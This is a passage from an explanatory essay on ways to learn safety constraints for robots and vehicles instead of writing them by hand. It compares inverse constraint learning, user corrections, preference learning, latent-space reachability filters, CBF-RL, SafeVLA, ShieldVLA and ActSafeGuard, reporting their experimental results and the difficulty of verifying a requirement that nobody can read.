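For each task k, the policy step chooses the policy π_k that maximises J(π_k, r_k), subject to J(π_k, c) ≤ δ. The constraint step chooses the constraint c that maximises the average over all tasks of J(π_k, c) − J(expert_k, c).

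The vehicle starts 36 m from the wall and has to reach it quickly. At first c is zero everywhere, so under the best policy the vehicle accelerates all the way and is travelling at 14 m/s when it is 3 m from the wall. The expert is never in that state, so the constraint step gives the state a high cost. The next policy has to avoid it, and the two steps repeat until the algorithm can no longer find states that the learner visits and the expert avoids.

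Different constraints can explain the same demonstrations. The fastest safe approach to a wall from 36 m away peaks at 12 m/s, so it fits both the rule "do not hit the wall" and the rule "do not hit the wall or exceed 12 m/s". On a longer road, the second rule would slow the vehicle unnecessarily. A demonstration from 60 m away would rule out the speed limit, because the expert would reach about 15 m/s. According to Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, researchers deal with this ambiguity by looking for the smallest set of constraints that makes the demonstrations likely, but searching every combination is intractable.

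More demonstrations do not remove all of the ambiguity. A driver who never hits the wall also never enters a state from which hitting it is inevitable, so the rules "do not touch the wall" and "keep at least v²/12 away" have the same best policies. Qadri and colleagues prove that this holds in general. They also prove that, with a perfect solver and an expert who sometimes visits every safe state, the method finds the second kind of rule, which forbids every state from which failure is inevitable, meaning everything outside the maximal safe set.

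This result would be very useful to an engineer because it gives the most permissive safe set without anyone writing down the failure set or solving the reachability equation. Qadri and colleagues tested the method on two simulated vehicles with three state variables, using about 200 demonstrations of driving around a circular obstacle. The learned constraint sets resembled the true sets, computed on a grid of eight million points, and the set for the less agile vehicle was larger. The errors came from places with few demonstrations. Adding more demonstrations took a lot of computation, because every round trains a new policy for every task. The "experts" were also trained policies that knew where the obstacle was, so the test does not show how well the method works with human demonstrators.

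### Why a learned constraint can be more cautious than a written one

Human experts do not visit every safe state. A careful driver at 12 m/s does not wait until the wall is 12 m away and then brake as hard as possible, so demonstrations from careful drivers alone give an algorithm no evidence that this state is safe. If all the demonstrators stay three seconds behind the car in front, the learned constraint may forbid a gap of two seconds. At 15 m/s, a two-second gap satisfies Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which requires at most 1.7 seconds with any of the braking values used earlier.

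Some methods make this worse by scoring whole trajectories. In one type described by Papadopoulos and Vouros, a network estimates the probability that each step resembles the demonstrations and multiplies these probabilities. Fifty steps that each score 0.95 give a product of only 0.08, and a single unfamiliar step can bring it close to zero. Papadopoulos and Vouros's own method scores each step separately. It is designed to keep the value of an unfamiliar step below that of the closest demonstrated one, but the system can still learn to take unfamiliar steps when they lead back to familiar states.

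A learned constraint can also be too cautious because it came from a different machine. Suppose the demonstrations come from a van that brakes at 4 m/s². At speed v, the van cannot avoid hitting a wall closer than v²/8, so the learned constraint rules out those states. If an engineer transfers this constraint to a car that brakes at 6 m/s², the car must stay 18 m from the wall at 12 m/s, although 12 m is enough. A written failure set contains only the wall, so it suits both vehicles.

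The opposite transfer, from the car to the van, is dangerous if the engineer treats the learned constraint as a finished safe set. The car's constraint allows 12 m/s at 13 m from the wall, but from that state the van would hit the wall at about 6 m/s. The engineer can avoid this by treating the learned constraint as a failure set and computing a new safe set for the van, which brings back the reachability problem.

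Demonstrations can also make the constraint too lax. The method assumes the experts were safe, but only about 63% of the vehicles in the German motorway recordings kept a safe distance throughout. A system trained on all of them would learn to tailgate. The method also assumes the engineer knows the experts' reward. If an expert drives slowly to save fuel and the stated reward counts only time, the algorithm may infer that higher speeds are unsafe.

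Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, need even less information. Their method learns a barrier function from the states an expert passes through, without knowing the expert's actions. It treats every expert state as safe and every state the learner visits as unsafe. The method reduced collisions in navigation tests, including some on a real robot car with obstacle layouts it had not met in training. But the second assumption becomes less accurate as the learner improves, because the states it visits are still labelled unsafe even when it drives well.

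### Labels, corrections and preferences

People often find it easier to recognise unsafe behaviour than to demonstrate safe behaviour. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, Low and Kumar (2024) therefore train a network on trajectories labelled safe or unsafe. The network summarises the trajectory so far, so it can learn requirements that depend on the past, such as obeying a police officer who is now hidden from view. The trained system has to keep the predicted share of safe trajectories above a threshold. This requirement is much weaker than a failure set, because with a threshold of 0.99 the system may be unsafe on one trip in a hundred.

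Xie and colleagues have a robot learn its safety constraint from corrections that users make while it works. Each correction gives only a direction, such as "left", and the robot rules out the versions of the constraint that conflict with it. If each correction ruled out half of the remaining versions, 20 corrections would leave about one in a million. Xie and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of corrections the robot needs to either learn a suitable constraint or establish that no constraint of the chosen form fits. In user studies with two simulated games and a real robot arm that poured water, tens of corrections were enough.

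The chosen form is

> g(ξ) = φ₀(ξ) + θ₁φ₁(ξ) + … + θ_rφ_r(ξ) ≤ 0,

where ξ is the planned trajectory, the features φ measure things like distance or tilt, and the robot learns the weights θ. An engineer still has to choose the features, so part of the writing remains. The robot also still solves an optimisation problem in every cycle. And the user has to make the corrections before anything goes wrong, which is reasonable when the robot is pouring water but not when it is driving at 100 km/h.

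A third source is people's preferences between pairs of trajectories. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, study the case where people have different goals but share a concern for safety. If everyone dislikes unsafe steps strongly enough, everyone prefers any safe trajectory to any unsafe one, and a reward learned from enough comparisons will rank them the same way. This condition is demanding because no gain in speed or comfort can make up for even one unsafe step, whereas many drivers evidently accept an unsafe following distance for such gains.

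The learned reward can also include goals unrelated to safety. Lin and Brown simulated a crowd in which one group supplied ten times as many comparisons as the others. In one task this group preferred to stand still, while others preferred to move fast, and everyone wanted to avoid certain areas. The learned reward correctly favoured trajectories that avoided those areas, but it also rewarded standing still. A robot that used it as a measure of safety would be slow only because the dominant group preferred that. Lin and Brown propose learning several safe skills from the comparisons and combining them for each new task. In their experiments this method was much less sensitive to one group's dominance.

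### Harms that people can see but not write down

The neural approximations described earlier estimate how close a system is to a failure set that someone has written down. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a method that also learns the failure set, using camera images. In the main example, a robot arm has to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. Writing a formula for this failure set would require the position of every sweet and a model of how a soft bag bends.

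The method has three learned parts. A world model compresses each image into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how an action will change it. A classifier, trained on images labelled safe or failed, gives each latent state a margin, which is negative if the failure has already happened. A third network solves the usual reachability equation using this margin and the world model, and is trained on the world model's predictions instead of on the real robot. During operation, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action and applies a learned fallback if the predicted safety value is too low.

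The first test was a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. This task does not need cameras, but it has only three state variables, so Nakamura and colleagues could calculate the correct answer on a grid. The filter learned from images of 2,000 random drives. It wrongly classified 2.1% of all states as unsafe and 0.3% as safe. A network trained with the true state and the written failure set made these errors in 0.8% and 1.1% of states. The image-based filter was therefore slightly more conservative, but it less often classified an unsafe state as safe, which is the more dangerous error. From 250 states in which the car could still avoid the obstacle, its fallback succeeded 240 times and the other network's succeeded 246 times.

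In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not to knock them over.

| Controller | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, penalty in training | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Filter that limits estimated risk to 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| The same filter with a limit of 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
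| Latent-space filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Each row covers 50 attempts. The risk-based filter became nearly useless when the researchers tightened its limit, while the latent-space filter prevented almost half of the accidents and never stopped the arm from finishing. In one recorded failure, the filter's safety value showed at step 14 that the blocks were bound to fall, while the classifier alone detected nothing until step 28, when the blocks had already fallen.

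The researchers recorded 1,300 trajectories with a real bag of Skittles and labelled the images by hand. The robot lifted the bag and spilled sweets in 150 trajectories, lifted it without spilling in another 150, and moved randomly in the rest. A deliberately bad controller, which lifted the bag by its closed end, spilled something in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were a single Skittle. A good controller spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

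These results support learning a requirement when it is especially hard to write, as with spilling sweets, for which nobody has a usable formula. But people still had to decide that one Skittle on the table counts as a failure. The filter also runs 15 times a second and uses a large vision network, so it doesn't avoid the online computation.

The learned filter also needs examples of the harm, because it can protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict. Spilling sweets 150 times does little harm, but nobody can collect 150 recordings of a robot dropping a hot pan on a child. Gaps in the data can also make the filter conservative. When Nakamura and colleagues left right turns out of the car's training data, the filter classified a state as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle.

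### Building safety into training

Yang and colleagues designed CBF-RL so that the finished machine could run without the filter. During training in simulation, a control barrier function corrects unsafe actions, and the learner loses points whenever it proposes one. By the end of training, the learner should propose safe actions by itself. Yang and colleagues compared versions of the method on a simple simulated task in which a robot had to reach a goal among obstacles in 1,000 random environments.

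| Training | Success with the filter running | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

The policy trained with both the filter and the penalty learns most of the requirement. But removing the filter raised its failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%, which is a large increase to accept for saving some computation. The policy trained with only the filter had learned to depend on it, and did worse without it than a policy that had never had one. Most of the benefit seems to come from the penalty, since adding the filter during training improved the result by less than one percentage point. With random disturbances, the combination did better, at 91.7% against 87.6%.

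Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, which then ran without a filter. It walked round obstacles when following its commands would have made it hit them, and it climbed 30 cm-high steps that made a conventionally trained version stumble. The researchers do not say how many attempts it made, so these demonstrations show that the method can work on a real robot but not how often it does.

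CBF-RL removes the filter's online computation, but an engineer still has to write the barrier function. For the stairs, this function is the distance between the robot's foot and the next riser. The robot also learns any conservatism in the barrier. If an engineer trained the vehicle with γ = 0.5, it would learn to start slowing 36 m from the wall when travelling at 12 m/s, and changing γ would require retraining.

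Leaving out the filter also saved little computation in these tests, because each task had a single barrier condition, for which Yang and colleagues derive an exact formula that needs no solver. They used the formula to speed up training, but it could also run on the robot. Their better reason for leaving out the filter is that a robot's sensors are noisy, and a filter given the wrong position may make the wrong correction. A policy trained with noise may cope better, though it still has to act on the same readings.

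SafeVLA uses constrained reinforcement learning to train vision-language-action models to complete tasks while keeping the expected total amount of unsafe behaviour below a limit. This is weaker than a hard requirement. *VLSA* (2025) agrees that such training makes models safer, but argues that nothing enforces the limits once the robot is running, so its behaviour depends solely on the network's output. The paper proposes adding an explicit safety layer.

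*ShieldVLA* (2026) also builds safety into the training but changes the objective. It criticises methods like SafeVLA for trading reward against safety cost everywhere, which can leave some violations or make the robot too cautious. Its method uses images to estimate where the robot can still stay safe. Training maximises the reward within that region and teaches the robot to recover near its edge. Across five sets of tasks, this reduced the total safety cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 0.13. A vision-language model scores the images according to a rubric, which avoids labelling by hand. Someone still has to write the rubric, so ShieldVLA moves the specification from formulas into ordinary language that an AI system interprets.

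### When safe examples are not enough

The simplest form of learned safety is to show a robot only acceptable behaviour and let it imitate. Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ActSafeGuard*, tested this on a simulated two-armed robot in four tasks, such as lifting a pot and hanging up a mug. They collected 300 successful demonstrations of each task and set each joint's limits at the smallest and largest angles in them, so every demonstration met the limits. They trained two large models on this data: π0.5, a vision-language-action model, and Fast-WAM, which also learns to predict future images.

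The trained π0.5 kept all its joints within their position limits in only 51% of steps on average, and Fast-WAM in 23%. Adding limits on how far each joint could move in one step lowered these figures to 48% and 20%. The worst case was Fast-WAM placing a shoe. It met the position limits in 6% of steps but completed the task in 93% of attempts.

The violations were probably less serious than these figures suggest. A step counts as a violation if any of 12 joints is outside its limits, so if each joint independently stayed within its limits 95% of the time, only 54% of steps would comply. Many of the limits are also exactly zero, probably because a joint rested there, so even a tiny error in one direction breaks them. Ma and colleagues don't report how large the violations were. The results show that imitation does not reproduce a hard limit, but they don't show that the robots were often in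 danger. They also aren't direct evidence about SafeVLA or CBF-RL, which penalise violations in training.

Ma and colleagues still want explicit enforcement because a single bad action can damage the robot or its surroundings, however good the average is. Their method, ActSafeGuard, builds the limits into the way these models generate actions. The models start from random numbers and turn them into a sequence of actions in 10 or 20 small steps. If a step x → x + d would cross a limit of the form aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ, ActSafeGuard multiplies it by

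> s = min(1, smallest value of (bᵢ − aᵢ·x)/(aᵢ·d) over the limits that d approaches).

For example, if a joint angle is at 0.9 with a limit of 1.0 and the model outputs an increase of 0.2, s is 0.5, which halves the increase so that the angle stops at 1.0. As long as the random numbers start within the limits, the final actions are within them too.

The same calculation runs during training, so the model learns to move along a limit instead of pushing against it. This can matter because, at a limit, s is zero for any step that points outwards, which also blocks the other values that share the calculation. When the researchers stopped the model from learning how s responds to its proposals, its success rate fell from 98% to 3% at placing the shoe, but only from 97% to 95% on another task.

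With ActSafeGuard, every step met the limits. The average success rate for π0.5 was 80% to 82%, compared with 75% without limits, and for Fast-WAM it was 82% to 83%, compared with 83% without limits. Clipping the finished actions also kept every step within the limits, with average success rates of 77% for π0.5 and 80% to 82% for Fast-WAM. Each average covers 400 attempts, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. But two other ways of enforcing the limits lowered Fast-WAM's success rate to about 76% to 77%. One moved any generation step that broke a limit back to the boundary, and the other mapped the allowed actions onto a ball and trained the model in those coordinates. Explicit enforcement therefore need not lower success rates much in these tasks, but the effect depends on the method.

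ActSafeGuard has the usual drawbacks of an explicit requirement. Someone has to set the limits, from the demonstrations or from knowledge of the task. The engineer has to train the model with the safeguard in place, and the robot has to calculate s at every generation step. Ma and colleagues don't report how long this calculation takes, but it needs no solver. The limits must also be simple enough for the robot to calculate where a step would cross them, which is true of limits on joint angles but not of a requirement to avoid spilling sweets.

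### Which costs each alternative removes

| Method | Writing the requirement | Safe actions lost | Computation during operation | What someone has to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse constraint learning | Demonstrations and a known reward replace the formula | Often more, if the demonstrations miss safe states | Remains if a filter enforces the result | A learned constraint |
| Corrections from users | Users set the weights, engineers choose the features | Depends on the users | Remains | A short formula with learned weights |
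| Latent-space filter | Labelled images replace the formula | Few in tests, more if the data have gaps | Remains, with larger networks | Three learned parts |
| CBF-RL | Remains | The policy inherits the barrier's conservatism | No filter | The barrier, and whether the policy obeys it |
| SafeVLA | Someone still has to define the costs | Possibly some, according to *ShieldVLA* | No filter | Whether the policy obeys the cost limits |
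| ActSafeGuard | Remains | Few in tests | A short calculation per generation step | The written limits |

No method in the table removes all three costs, so the fourth premise is false for these methods. Most methods that replace the formula still run a filter or an optimisation, and those that remove the filter still need someone to define the harm. A designer could combine the two kinds, for example by learning a barrier from demonstrations and then using it in CBF-RL. This would remove both the formula and the filter, but nobody could read the requirement and nothing would enforce it.

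### Checking a requirement nobody can read

The German zipper formula requires one car to be to the left of another, and a reader can spot this flaw in the formula itself. If a network had learned the same rule from recordings in which only right-hand lanes ended, an engineer would discover the flaw only by testing the network where a left-hand lane ends. To run that test, the engineer would have to think of the missing case, which learning was supposed to make unnecessary.

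Learned constraints are easier to inspect when they depend on few variables. In Vishwakarma and colleagues' simplest test, the constraint depends only on the robot's position, so they can draw it on a map and anyone can see whether it surrounds the expert's route sensibly. The latent state in Nakamura and colleagues' car test consists of 544 numbers, and the one for the Skittles has more than 98,000, which is too many dimensions for anyone to draw a safe set. Nakamura and colleagues could check the car's safe set thoroughly because a grid gave the right answer, but a task with a known right answer does not need a learned requirement. For the Skittles, they could only run the robot and count the spills.

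It takes many trials to show by counting that spills are rare. Fifteen runs without a spill would show, with 95% confidence, only that the robot spills in fewer than about 18% of runs. The result also applies only to similar conditions. The Skittles filter worked with bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the vision network recognised the new bags as similar, while the world model had never learned how they move. A written rule can fail in the same way if it is based on the wrong stiffness, but people can read that assumption and question it.

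Repairs to a learned requirement are also harder to check. An engineer who corrects one line of a written rule can usually tell which situations the change affects. Retraining a network on new examples can change its answer anywhere, so the engineer has to repeat the old tests. Low and Kumar point out that a separate safety model can take in new examples without a redesign of the rest of the system, which makes updates easier, but someone still has to test the result.

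The contrast with written requirements is partly one of degree, because a rule about pedestrians already depends on a network that detects them. Engineers can also use both. Vishwakarma and colleagues suggest taking the lower of two barrier functions,

> h(s) = min{h_written(s), h_learned(s)},

which is non-negative only in states that both accept. A robot arm could have a written rule against hitting people and a learned one against spilling. Mistakes in the learned part could then make the arm spill something or refuse safe movements, but could never make it accept a state that the written rule forbids. But as with any two barriers that engineers build separately, the combination may leave the arm with no permissible action.
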